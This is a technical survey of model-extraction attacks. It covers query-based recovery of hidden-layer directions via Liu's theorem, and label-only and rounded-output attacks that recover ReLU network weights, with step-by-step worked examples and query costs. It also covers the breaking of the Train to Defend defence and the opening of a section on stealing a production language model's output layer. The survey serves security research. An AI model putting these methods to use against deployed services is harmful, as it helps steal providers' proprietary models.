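| R | Radius of the ball around the origin where the copy has to be accurate |
| γ | Separation between the directions |
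| ε′ | Largest error allowed in the copy |
| δ | Largest probability of failure allowed |

There is a number N, polynomial in d, n, L, R, 1/γ and 1/ε′, that sets the required accuracy. If ε is below 1/N, the learner can build a function f̃ with

|f̃(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε′ for every x with ‖x‖ ≤ R,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the same quantities and in log(1/δ).

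Chen and colleagues bounded only the average error over Gaussian inputs, so their copy can be far off on rare inputs. Liu's bound rules out such errors within the ball. A very narrow bump in a response is too low to matter, because a response with Lipschitz constant L can't rise by ε′ over an interval shorter than ε′/L.

Corollary 2.8 gives the learner a unit vector close to vi or −vi for every response that differs from each linear function by at least the target accuracy somewhere between −R and R. Whether a response counts as non-linear therefore depends on R. The tanh function differs from its best straight-line fit by at most about 0.055 between −1 and 1, and by at most about 0.00008 between −0.1 and 0.1. A learner with a small R and a moderate target accuracy may treat a tanh unit as linear and miss its direction.

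The Lipschitz condition excludes the even-power networks of Tang and colleagues. Their own method exactly recovers the space spanned by the first layer's directions, with probability 1, if the oracle's answers are exact.

### Rebuilding the responses

If the learner knew the directions exactly, it could find the responses by calculus, and Ismailov gives a construction for functions of two inputs. Differentiating f along a vector perpendicular to vi removes the response along vi. After n − 2 such derivatives, only two responses contribute. In coordinates x and y along their directions, the remaining function S satisfies S(x, y) = S(x, 0) + S(0, y) − S(0, 0), so the learner can find the two parts separately. It then integrates step by step to recover the other responses.

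With 20 features, the learner needs 18th derivatives. If it estimates them from finite differences with a step of 0.1, an error in the oracle's answers may grow by a factor of 20^18, or about 3 × 10^23.

Liu avoids high derivatives by using the Fourier transform again. To estimate the transform of fℓ at a frequency y, the learner draws inputs x from a Gaussian with standard deviation ℓ in each coordinate, averages f(x)e^(−iy·x), and multiplies by ℓ^d. Each sample takes one query.

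Suppose the search has returned a direction u close to vi. Away from the origin, the other features contribute almost nothing on the line through u, so the estimate V(t) at the frequency tu is close to ℓ^(d−1) σ̂ℓ(t). The learner measures V(t) at points with a small spacing s and adds up the waves:

σ̃(z) = C + e^(z²/(2ℓ²)) · (s/√(2π)) · Σ e^(itz) V(t)/ℓ^(d−1).

The exponential in front of the sum undoes the Gaussian window. The sum leaves out both ends of the frequency range:

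- Very high frequencies matter little because the response is Lipschitz. For a response between −1 and 1, dropping everything above a frequency B changes it by at most 2L√(2ℓ/B).
- Frequencies below about ℓ^(−0.9) are unusable because all the lines meet at the origin. Waves that slow are almost constant between −R and R, so a single constant C can replace them. Liu assumes that each response is zero at z = 0, which determines C.

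This step needs an accurate direction, especially when ℓ is large. In the earlier example with two sine waves and ℓ = 100, the search returned a direction u about 0.9 degrees away from v1. The spot at 2v1 is 0.031 away from the line through u, which is three times the width of a tube, so the transform along that line reaches less than 1% of its true height. With ℓ = 10, the tubes are ten times wider and the transform reaches 95% of its true height along the same line. The learner then recovers about 0.95 sin(2z) instead of sin(2z). Liu therefore uses a very large ℓ to find the directions and a smaller one to rebuild the responses.

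All this assumes responses between −1 and 1. For unbounded responses such as ReLU, the learner applies the same steps to the smoothed slopes from the search, one for each coordinate axis. It then integrates them to get the smoothed function, again as a sum of ridge functions along the recovered directions. The accuracy depends on η, the standard deviation of the Gaussian displacements used for smoothing.

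The slope of the response 10 ReLU(z − 1) from the first example jumps from 0 to 10 at z = 1. Smoothing turns this jump into a steep ramp a few η wide, and integrating the ramp gives a copy of the response with a rounded corner, which is too high by at most about 4η. A smaller η makes the copy more accurate but the ramp steeper, and the ramp's steepness is the Lipschitz constant for the bounded problem. Liu bounds the total error by 3RdnLη. For d = n = 100, R = L = 1 and ε′ = 0.01, η has to be about 3 × 10^−7, which allows a Lipschitz constant of up to three million.

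For unbounded responses, the theorem guarantees recovery of the sum, but not of the individual responses. For example, if the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), adding 0.6z to the first response and 0.8z to the second, and subtracting z from the third, leaves f unchanged. According to a classical result in Ismailov's notes, the responses in a sum of k ridge functions with known directions are unique up to polynomials of degree k − 2. The Lipschitz bound restricts these polynomials to linear ones.

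### Accurate numbers at every input

The learner computes Liu's estimates by multiplying and averaging the oracle's answers, so the oracle has to return real numbers. Class probabilities will do if the learner can convert them back to f. With two classes, a service might return p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the learner can compute f = log(p/(1 − p)). This conversion can magnify errors. At f = 10, an error of 10^−6 in p becomes an error of about 0.02 in f. A class label gives only the sign of f, and that sign is generally not a sum of features, so the theorem doesn't apply.

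The theorem allows any error of size up to ε at each input, but in practice the kind of error matters a great deal. Suppose the oracle adds fresh random noise with mean zero to every answer. The mass estimate averages products of two answers, and independent noise in the two cancels in the average, so the learner only needs more pairs. The learner can also repeat each query and average the answers. A million repeats reduce noise of size 0.1 to about 0.0001.

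Repeating a query doesn't reduce an error that is a fixed function of the input, such as rounding, because the oracle gives the same wrong answer every time. Averaging over different inputs may remove some of the error if it varies irregularly between inputs, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, a provider could add 0.01 sin(5w·x) to every answer, where w is a secret direction. The answers are then a sum of n + 1 features, and the learner can't tell from any number of queries that one of them isn't part of the model.

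In Liu's bound on the error of a mass estimate, more pairs likewise reduce the sampling error but not the contribution of ε. The theorem therefore requires ε to be small enough that a fixed error can't push the estimated mass of an empty slice above the threshold.

Liu doesn't give the exponents of N, but an inequality in the proof shows how demanding the condition is. For bounded responses that vary by at least Δ between −R and R, ε has to be below Δ²/(10⁶ℓ¹⁰), and ℓ has to be at least 20(R + L)/Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and R = L = 1, ℓ is at least 400 and ε has to be below about 10^−34. This bound is loose because of generous rounding in the proof, but even a tighter calculation would require more precision than the roughly 16 digits that 64-bit arithmetic offers.

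The algorithm can tolerate much larger errors when the features are easy to detect. In the example with two sine waves, answers that are off by 0.001 would change each mass estimate by at most 0.008, well below the threshold of 0.1.

### Inputs far outside the region of interest

The guarantee for the copy covers only the ball of radius R, but most of the queries lie far outside it. With ℓ = 100 and 784 inputs, the midpoint of a pair typically has length 2,000. A greyscale image with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 has length at most 28. Only about one in 180 of the midpoint's coordinates falls between 0 and 1, so a service that accepts only valid images would reject practically every query.

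An example that isn't in Liu's paper shows why a learner may need these long inputs. Let

h(t) = t²/2 for |t| ≤ 1, and h(t) = |t| − 1/2 beyond.

This response is non-linear and has Lipschitz constant 1. Choose any two perpendicular directions v1 and v2 in the plane. If ‖x‖ ≤ 1, both projections lie between −1 and 1, so

h(v1·x) + h(v2·x) = ½(v1·x)² + ½(v2·x)² = ½‖x‖².

The result doesn't depend on which pair we chose. An API that rejects inputs longer than 1 therefore reveals nothing about the pair, even if its answers are exact and the number of queries is unlimited. A single longer input can distinguish the candidates. For example, at (2, 0), the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives 1.5, while the two diagonal directions give about 1.83.

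Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem in general. If the API accepts inputs up to length M, a response equal to t²/(2M) for |t| ≤ M and |t| − M/2 for larger |t| hides the pair in the same way and still has Lipschitz constant 1. Liu's theorem can guarantee recovery of the directions in these examples only because the learner may query beyond any such limit. The limit doesn't protect the model's behaviour here, though, because any perpendicular pair gives an exact copy on all the inputs that the API accepts.

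In other cases, a limit on what queries can reveal also protects the network's behaviour from being copied. In *Entropy and sampling numbers of classes of ridge functions*, Mayer, Ullrich and Vybíral (2013) proved such a limit for a single ridge function on the unit ball, with all queries inside the ball. For any deterministic algorithm with at most 2^(d−1) queries, the worst-case error stays above a constant that doesn't depend on d, even if the algorithm chooses each query based on the earlier answers. For d = 100, that is about 6 × 10^29 queries.

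The hard cases are again responses that stay at zero until the projection is close to 1, so every query may return zero. Mayer and colleagues found that the ridge functions they studied are hardly more varied than functions of a single variable, so the difficulty of learning them comes from the limited access.

Longer inputs remove this difficulty. Suppose the response is zero except for a bump where the projection onto v is between 0.9 and 1.1. In 100 dimensions, a random point on the unit sphere almost never has a projection that large. If the learner instead draws inputs the way Liu's algorithm draws its midpoints, with ℓ = 100, about one in 900 has a projection in that range, regardless of the dimension.

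Mayer and colleagues noticed a similar effect in the method of Cohen and colleagues, which measures the response along the diagonal of a cube. If the inputs must also stay in the unit ball, the diagonal is much shorter. For v = (1, 0, ..., 0) in 100 dimensions, points on the diagonal then have a projection onto v of at most 0.1, and the measured responses may all be zero.

Some models can still be recovered when inputs are limited. Mayer and colleagues show that the gradient method for a single direction, with its d + 1 queries, still works inside the ball if the response has a slope of at least some known κ at the origin and the slope doesn't change too abruptly. A learner can also detect the kinks of a ReLU network if they lie within the permitted inputs.

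### A known input space and separated directions

The learner also must know the space in which the function is a sum of features. Many services transform the customer's input before passing it to the network. If the transformation multiplies the input by a matrix A, then v·(Ax) = (Aᵀv)·x, so the function is still a sum of features in the original input. The learner can copy the function, but it recovers the directions of the vectors Aᵀv and can't convert them to those of v without knowing A. The transformation may also bring two directions closer together, which reduces γ.

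With other transformations, the output is no longer a sum of ridge functions of the input. Suppose a service takes the logarithms of two positive inputs and then applies a single unit, tanh(log x1 − log x2). The output is constant along rays from the origin, where x1/x2 is constant, whereas a ridge function would be constant along parallel lines. A learner who knows about the logarithms can submit e^(z1) and e^(z2) to give the unit any inputs z1 and z2.

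There is no equivalent for ordinary text input. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector from a fixed list, and the customer can't submit the vectors in between.

The separation γ is a milder condition in high dimensions. Among 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, even the closest pair is typically separated by an angle whose sine is above 0.8. In the plane, n directions always include two whose lines are at most 180/n degrees apart, so γ has to shrink as n grows. The number of queries remains polynomial in 1/γ.

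### What a run would cost

Liu reports no experiments, so any estimate of the cost has to come from the bounds. Suppose the oracle's answers are exact, and the learner wants one mass estimate with an error of at most 0.01, measured as before in units of (πℓ²)^(d/2), and a failure probability of 0.01. By the bound for mass estimates given earlier, which is Corollary 5.3 in Liu's paper, it needs

m = 64 · 2 log(800)/0.01² ≈ 8.6 million

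samples. Each sample takes two queries, so the estimate costs about 17 million queries. Carlini and colleagues used about three million for their entire attack on a ReLU network with 128 hidden units.

The search needs many such estimates but can reuse answers for all slices with the same widths. In 100 dimensions there are 98 sets of widths, one for each coordinate after the second. On the coarse grid considered earlier, the search tries fewer than 10^8 slices. The number of pairs needed depends only logarithmically on the allowed failure probability, so about 32 million pairs for each set of widths are enough to make all the estimates reliable at once. The total is about six billion queries.

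The constants in the bound are loose. With 8.6 million pairs, the typical error is about 0.0003, so a practical version could probably use hundreds of times fewer queries. But an error of 0.01 is small enough only if every feature has well over 0.01 of mass in some slice. If the mass is ten times smaller, the learner needs a hundred times as many pairs. With the ε of 10^−34 from the proof, a single estimate would take more than 10^70 pairs. The theorem shows that the work required doesn't grow exponentially with the number of dimensions or features, but it doesn't provide a usable attack.

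Computer arithmetic sets another limit. One step in rebuilding the responses requires ℓ to be at least (20nR)^10, which is about 10^33 for n = 100 and R = 1. Neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about 10^17 apart, so a service using this format couldn't calculate the projection v·x accurately enough to evaluate the response. Other choices in the proof might reduce the required ℓ, but a ReLU network has the same problem at much smaller values. If its output is around two billion, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 2 × 10^−7 apart, and the theorem requires the same absolute accuracy there as near the origin.

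### What the theorem implies about superposition

Liu presents the theorem as a contribution to interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations represent. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that networks represent features as directions, often in superposition. Liu concludes that a learner can still identify such features efficiently. This follows from the theorem for any function that is a sum of features with non-linear responses, but it is less clear whether the features these researchers look for have this form.

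The best case is a model from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), trained to compress n features into m < n dimensions and then reconstruct them. The model maps the feature values x to a hidden vector h = Wx and computes the reconstruction ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When most feature values were usually zero, the model represented more than m features by giving them directions that weren't perpendicular.

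If Wj is the jth column of W, the jth output is ReLU(Wj·h + bj), which is a ridge function of h. Any weighted sum of the outputs is therefore a sum of features in m dimensions. Liu's theorem applies to this sum if the learner can set h to any vector and the directions are well separated.

The second condition fails for one arrangement that Elhage and colleagues observed. As the features became sparser, the models at first represented some of them in pairs with exactly opposite directions. Each pair lies on a single line, so its two responses merge into one ridge function in the weighted sum, and Liu's algorithm would return one direction for the two features.

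"Feature" also means different things in the two papers. For Elhage and colleagues, the hidden vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. For Liu, a feature is a direction along which the function responds to its input. The two kinds of direction coincide in the toy model because the same matrix W produces the hidden vector and computes the reconstruction, but they needn't in a network that uses different matrices. Elhage and colleagues caution that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their models.

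In a deep network, a hidden vector passes through several more layers before it affects the output, so the function is generally not a sum of features. This can happen with only two layers. The function ReLU(ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1) has kinks along a line that bends where it crosses the axes, whereas the kinks of a ridge function form complete straight lines. A learner could notice the problem by comparing its copy with the oracle's answers at new inputs, but the theorem guarantees nothing for such a function.

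For a single hidden layer, the sum is exact. However, an interpretability researcher who has the network can read these directions from its weight matrix and doesn't need the search. An outsider with only query access could benefit from the search, but can usually choose only the model's input, not its hidden vectors.

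## Attacks when the API returns only labels or rounded scores

The methods so far need accurate scores, but many services return only a label or a score rounded to a few decimal places. Returning only labels would stop the 2020 attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, but later attacks work with labels alone. They use the fact that a kink in the scores also bends the boundary between two classes, and an attacker can find that bend from the labels.

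### From labels to a hidden direction

Take a classifier with three inputs that returns label A when

g(x) = x3 − 1 + ReLU(0.6x1 + 0.8x2) + 2 ReLU(x2)

is positive, and label B otherwise. Since x3 = ReLU(x3) − ReLU(−x3), this is a ReLU network with four hidden units. The two classes meet where g(x) = 0, which is the surface

x3 = 1 − ReLU(0.6x1 + 0.8x2) − 2 ReLU(x2).

It looks like a sheet of paper with straight folds, and each fold lies where a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker sees only labels and proceeds roughly as Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, describe:

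1. Find a point on the boundary. The input (3, −3, 0) has label B and (3, −3, 3) has label A. Bisection between them leads to (3, −3, 1), and 40 queries locate this point to within about 3 × 10^−12.
2. Measure the slope. After a step of 0.1 in x1 or x2, a new bisection along x3 finds the boundary at the same height. The sheet is flat here, so its normal (the direction at right angles to it) is (0, 0, 1).
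3. Walk along the boundary until it bends. In the x1 direction, the height stays at 1 as far as (4, −3, 1) and then falls.
4. Measure the slope on the far side. At (5, −3, 0.4), a step of 0.1 in x1 lowers the boundary by 0.06, and a step of 0.1 in x2 lowers it by 0.08. The normal is (0.6, 0.8, 1).

With raw outputs, the attacker could subtract the two gradients to get the hidden direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Labels reveal each gradient's direction but not its length, so the attacker can't do this subtraction. The fold runs along (0.8, −0.6, 0), and on its own it shows only that the hidden direction lies somewhere in the plane perpendicular to that line.

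The attacker can find the unit's direction from a second fold of the same unit. Where x2 is positive, another unit is on and tilts the sheet. The attacker finds a fold there at (−4, 3, −5), where the sheet's normals on either side are (0, 2, 1) and (0.6, 2.8, 1). This fold runs along (0.8, −0.6, 1.2). Only multiples of (0.6, 0.8, 0) are perpendicular to both folds, so the unit's direction must be one of them. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Extraction meets Distillation* that two folds of a first-layer unit determine its direction up to sign whenever there are at least three inputs and the folds aren't parallel.

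The attacker also has to work out which folds belong to the same unit. With 784 inputs, each fold has 782 dimensions. Two folds from the same unit together span that unit's 783-dimensional plane of kinks, while folds from different units usually span all 784 dimensions.

The normals also determine the sign of the unit's direction. On the side where the unit is off, the normal is a combination of the other units' directions, which in the example are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Only (0, 2, 1) is a combination of these, so the unit is on where the normal is (0.6, 2.8, 1). This test works in the first layer when the other units' directions don't span the input space, as with 128 units and 784 inputs.

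Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same linear function to each, leaves every label unchanged. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore hope to copy the labels but not the original scores.

### What the implemented attacks achieved

The first label-only attack of this kind, in 2024, took exponential time to determine the signs. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a polynomial-time attack at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025. However, their experiments on trained networks were not full black-box tests because, as Ito and colleagues point out, the program used the network's own weights to compute normals and detect switching units.

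A later version of the Eurocrypt paper adds a complete attack that uses only labels, and tests it on a network with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and 10 outputs (3,498 parameters). The network was untrained. It had orthogonal weights, and its biases were adjusted so that each hidden unit was on for about half of the sampled inputs. Ito and colleagues argue that the orthogonal weights and the adjusted biases both make the signs much easier to recover.

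Another obstacle was the time it took to group the folds. The Eurocrypt attack compares them in pairs, with an expensive matrix calculation for each pair. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, found two cheaper tests:

- They take the two normals at each of two folds. If both folds belong to the same unit, both pairs of normals span planes that contain its hidden direction, so the four normals span only three dimensions.
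- They compute an approximate direction from each fold separately, then check whether two such directions are nearly parallel.

With 2,000 folds, the second test took about a minute, where the older method needs about 847 hours.

The table lists attacks that used only labels. Chen, Tang and colleagues attacked networks including LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, which applies the same few weights to every patch of an image. Ito and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

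| Attack | Inputs, hidden layers, outputs | Parameters | Part recovered | Queries | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | 64, 4 × 64, 10 | 17,290 | First layer, without signs | 2^24.3 | 3 minutes | Parameter error up to 2^−44 |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Same network | 17,290 | Second layer, without signs | 2^30.8 | 4.2 hours | Parameter error up to 2^−41 |
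| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Same network | 17,290 | 26 of 64 third-layer units, without signs | 2^32.2 | 6.6 hours | Parameter error up to 2^−36 |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | LeNet-5 | 2,572 in the part attacked | Both convolutional layers | 2^31.0 | 12.7 hours | Parameter error up to 2^−36 |
| Ito and colleagues | 784, 4 × 16, 10 (digits) | 13,546 | Whole network | 2^32.3 | 2 minutes after collecting folds | 98.5% of labels agree |
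| Ito and colleagues | 784, 6 × 16, 10 (digits) | 14,090 | Whole network | 2^36.6 | Over an hour after collecting folds | 99.9% of labels agree |
| Ito and colleagues | 784, 4 × 16, 10 (clothing) | 13,546 | Whole network | 2^32.3 | 4 minutes after collecting folds | 100.0% of labels agree |
| Ito and colleagues | 784, 6 × 16, 10 (clothing) | 14,090 | Whole network | 2^36.6 | About an hour or more after collecting folds | 99.7% of labels agree |

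Chen, Tang and colleagues also tried a network with 3,072 inputs and about 935,000 parameters. They recovered the first layer in 6.4 hours and 238 of the 256 units in the second in another 4.2 hours, again without signs. They used the network's true gradients to find the folds, so the experiment shows that the grouping works at this size but doesn't show that labels alone are enough.

Ito and colleagues recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of random Gaussian inputs. They also measured agreement on Gaussian inputs rather than images. A unit that is nearly always off for Gaussian inputs may well be on for pictures of digits, so the copies could agree with the original less often on the inputs that customers send.

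Attacks need far more queries when the API returns labels instead of scores. The label-only attack on a four-layer network used about 390,000 queries per parameter, while the 2020 score-based attack on a network with 128 hidden units used about 30. At 1,000 queries a second, the four-layer attack would take two months and the six-layer attack more than three years. Nearly all of these queries are used to collect folds. Each fold takes roughly 265,000 queries because its normal has 784 components and the attacker needs a separate bisection for each.

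### Is the attack really polynomial?

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, questioned the Eurocrypt attack's claim about the number of queries. A polynomial running time is of little use if the attacker can't find the folds. One difficulty is that a unit that is on for every input never switches, so it creates no folds to find.

Such units are unlikely in a first layer that accepts any input, because every unit with a non-zero weight vector switches somewhere. From the second layer on, each layer's inputs are never negative, so a unit with only positive weights and a positive bias is always on.

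Some second-layer weights are also hard to measure. When a first-layer unit is off at a fold of a second-layer unit, its output is zero, so that fold contains no information about the weight between the two. If the first-layer unit is on at only one in a million of these folds, the attacker has to collect about a million of them to measure that weight. If it is never on at any of them, this method can't find the weight, even though the weight can still affect the network elsewhere.

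Ito and colleagues answered their own objection with a method they call cross-layer extraction. A unit that is always on passes its input through unchanged, so its weights combine with those of the next layer, and the attacker measures the combined weights at the next layer's folds. Ito and colleagues' 2026 attack uses the same idea for weights that no fold reveals. For weights that only a few folds reveal, it follows a known fold towards a region where the missing unit is on.

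These methods worked on the networks in the table, but that doesn't prove a polynomial bound for all networks. Ito and colleagues collected 20,000 folds for four hidden layers and 400,000 for six, and the number of queries also grew by a factor of 20. They didn't report whether fewer folds would have been enough, and two depths are too few to tell polynomial from exponential growth. The artificial network in the Eurocrypt paper doesn't resolve this either, because it was designed so that every hidden unit switches often.

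### Deeper layers and unknown architectures

After recovering the first layer and its signs, the attacker moves on to the second, as in the attacks on raw outputs. Errors carry over from one layer to the next, and the attacker has less control over the inputs to each deeper layer.

The test for signs also gets harder, because the attacker doesn't yet know which of the other units are on. The Eurocrypt attack walks along the boundary in both directions from a fold and measures how far it gets before a unit in a later layer switches. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the target unit is on. A single fold isn't reliable, so the attack takes a vote over 100 to 1,000 folds per unit, and each walk needs new queries.

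Ito and colleagues find the sign from the normals they already have. Where the target unit is on, the normal includes a component along that unit's direction, so it tends to be closer to parallel with that direction, pointing either the same way or the opposite way. They correct for distortion by earlier layers, then compare the normals on the two sides over about 50 folds. They tested this method and the boundary walk on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, using 50 folds per unit and the exact weights of the earlier layers. In the second to fifth layers, their method got 506 of 510 signs right and the boundary walk got 337.

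Earlier attacks that used raw outputs could barely extract the first three layers of trained networks, but one presented at Eurocrypt 2026 consistently extracts at least eight, from networks trained on MNIST or on the colour images of CIFAR-10. Here too, the attacker can't measure some weights because a unit in the previous layer is off, which reduces how much of the deeper layers the attack recovers.

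A partial recovery can produce a poor copy. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt two CIFAR-10 classifiers with help no real attacker would have, including the true gradients and hidden activations. After further training on the original's labels, the copies agreed with the originals on only 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs. They still did better on three measures of behaviour than comparison copies trained on the labels alone.

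Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the width of each. Shen and colleagues removed this assumption for fully connected ReLU networks with raw outputs. Their attack guesses a width for the current layer, starting at 1, and looks for signs that the guess is wrong:

- If the guess is too large, the attacker includes units that don't exist, and the next layer appears to give them zero weight. With a true width of 16 and a guess of 20, every weight vector recovered in the next layer ends in four zeros.
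- If the guess is right, the 2020 test for signs works: changing one unit's input while holding the others fixed leaves the output the same in exactly one direction. If the guess is too small, the attacker fails to hold the missing units fixed, and the output changes in both directions.

The attack also needs a way to detect when it has reached the last hidden layer and can stop. Only the output weights lie between a unit in that layer and the output, so the factor that multiplies the jump is the same at every kink of that unit. In earlier layers, the factor can change from kink to kink because it depends on which later units are on.

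*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how to infer a convolutional network's architecture from the positions of its non-zero weights. A unit that looks at a 5 × 5 patch has non-zero weights only on that patch, and the distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the filter moves at each step. An attacker can recover these weights from either raw outputs or labels. The method recovered the architecture of every network tested exactly, with a few extra queries, so keeping the architecture secret gives little protection against attackers who can already recover the weights.

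### Activations other than ReLU

The attacks need a sudden change in slope, which several other activations also have. The parametric ReLU (PReLU) returns z for positive z and sz for negative z, with s learned separately for each unit. It still has a kink at zero, but the jump in gradient there is 1 − s times as large as in a ReLU.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, found that the 2020 method for measuring weights also works on PReLU networks, but its test for signs fails because a PReLU unit affects the output on both sides of its kink. They recover the sign and the slope together. One version of their method does this by comparing the network's linear formulas on either side of a kink.

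For example, if a network has a single hidden layer with linearly independent weight vectors, the gradient on each side of a unit's kink is a unique combination of those vectors. If the unit's coefficient is 2 on one side and 0.5 on the other, its input is positive on the side where the coefficient is 2, and its slope for negative inputs is 0.5/2 = 0.25.

The attacker must know the architecture and that every activation is a PReLU with a slope between 0 and 1, but doesn't need to know the slopes. The upper limit is a mild restriction, because a unit with slope 4 computes the same function as one with the opposite direction, slope 1/4 and a rescaled output weight. Chen, Dong and colleagues also assume 64-bit arithmetic and that the attacker can choose the inputs. They demonstrated complete attacks from raw outputs and from the probabilities of the most likely classes, and the number of classes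 returned made little difference. But they warn that their method and the 2020 attack both fail when a layer is much wider than the one before it.

The leaky ReLU has a fixed slope for negative inputs, and Biswas and colleagues assume the attacker knows this slope. A leaky unit still responds to negative inputs, so it can reveal more about the layers behind it. On their largest artificial network, again with privileged access, they recovered 51 to 57 units of the deepest hidden layer with leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. Leaky ReLU didn't have this advantage in every network and layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also covers leaky ReLU and several other activations, and Asselineau, Derbez, Fouque and Minaud have attacked deep networks with further non-linear activations. All of these attacks are designed for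 particular kinds of activation, unlike Liu's algorithm for a single hidden layer.

### Rounded answers and finite precision

A provider that wants to return scores can round them. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded each output to a multiple of 2^−31, or about 5 × 10^−10. This stopped the 2020 attack completely and changed the outputs by about one part in 10^10.

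The original attack fails on rounded outputs because it compares outputs at inputs that are very close together. Rounding to a multiple of 2^−31 changes each output by up to 2.3 × 10^−10. A slope measured over a step of 10^−6 may then be off by 0.0005, but over a step of 0.01 it is off by at most 5 × 10^−8. The network is linear between kinks, so longer steps there don't make the slope less accurate. Noman and colleagues therefore adapted the attack to use longer steps and recovered models despite the rounding.

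With smooth activations, longer steps make the estimates less exact, but they can still work despite much coarser rounding. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) tests this on one network with the smooth activation GELU. The attacker directly queries a feed-forward block, a component of the transformers used in current language models, and receives outputs rounded to four decimal places. The score for recovered directions was 0.33 with a step of 0.01 and 0.92 with a step of 0.30. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10^−4 gave similar results.

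The longer step gives better results because it reduces the effect of rounding on the second differences. Each rounded answer may be off by up to 0.00005, which can put the estimate off by 2 at the shorter step but by about 0.002 at the longer one. A provider who tested the defence with only the shorter step would conclude that it worked. The experiment covers one network and one run of the attack, so it doesn't show that every level of rounding fails.

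Attackers can extract small networks even from labels, the coarsest possible rounding, by using very precise inputs to make up for the imprecise outputs. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any real-valued input and that the network computes with high precision. If a service accepts only images with 256 brightness levels, the attacker can locate the boundary only to within 1/255. For a step of 0.1, this causes an error of about 4% in a slope, which is far too large for the calculations above.

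Even small errors matter when a unit's folds are nearly parallel. Biswas and colleagues bound the sine of the angle between the recovered and the true direction by 2e/δ, where e is the combined error in the measured fold directions and δ shrinks as the folds become parallel. In the three-input example, δ is 0.6, so if each fold direction is off by 0.001, the recovered direction is off by at most 0.3 degrees. If the second unit's output weight were 0.02 instead of 2, that unit would barely tilt the sheet, and the bound would rise to about 19 degrees. More folds of the same unit can help if their directions differ enough.

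### Training a network to resist extraction

Another way to protect a network is to train it so that its units are hard to tell apart. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented this as the first defence against attacks that recover parameters. During training, they add a penalty to the usual measure of error:

λ Σ ‖wi − wj‖²,

where the sum runs over chosen pairs of units in a layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore pulls the two weight vectors in each pair together. The idea was that similar units would switch on and off together, so that an attacker would measure a mixture of their directions at each kink. Protecting the first layer might be enough, because existing attacks need it to reach the others.

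The defence adds no computation when the network answers queries, and Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks did not succeed within 48 hours. In a press release from their university (NC State, 2025), Kurian said "we know this mechanism works", but Aysu expected attackers to get around such measures eventually.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, did so the following year. They examined six of the defence's published networks, which were trained on MNIST and had layers of 8 to 64 units, and found that similar units rarely switch together. At the kinks found by the original attack, no step of 10^−4.5 or less crossed the kinks of two first-layer units. A step of 10^−4 did so in 15 of about 300,000 tests on one network and never on the others. Units with similar weights can still switch at different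 inputs, so a short enough step crosses only one of their kinks.

The old attack failed at a later stage, when it grouped measurements from different kinks. It assigned two measured weight vectors to the same unit if enough of their components agreed after rescaling. With 784 inputs, ten matching components were enough, however much the other 774 differed. The defence made such partial matches common. Each false match joined two whole groups, so in four of the protected networks the attack merged all the first-layer units into one.

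Wu and colleagues changed only this rule. Their version finds the scale that best fits one vector to the other across all components, then checks the remaining mismatch. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 9) agree in three components when the first is doubled. The best scale is about 2.13, which leaves a mismatch of 6%, far more than measurement error, so the vectors belong to different units. The rule also requires the biases to agree at the same scale, which separates units whose planes of kinks are parallel.

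With the new rule, first-layer recovery rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with relative errors of at most 2^−22.27, or about 2 × 10^−7. Wu and colleagues used raw outputs and tested only the protected layer, without signs, so they didn't demonstrate a complete extraction or any extraction from labels. But a stronger penalty may not make the defence work, because if two units end up with identical weights and biases, they act as a single unit, and the attacker can copy the function without separating them.

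## Recovering the output layer of a production language model

The attacks described so far succeed on small networks, and most work from the input towards the output. None of them applies directly to a commercial language model, because it has billions of weights and accepts only text. In 2024, two groups of researchers started from the output instead and extracted information about the last layer of models that OpenAI was selling.

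### What a table of logits gives away

A language model computes a hidden state h from a sequence of tokens. This is a vector whose length d is the width of the model. The model then multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The entries of Wh are the logits for the next token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so all its logit vectors lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 32,000-dimensional space.

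Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this observation into an attack. (Carlini and Jagielski, who also took part, had worked on the 2020 attack on ReLU networks.) To see how it works, take a vocabulary of five tokens, a width of two and, row by row,

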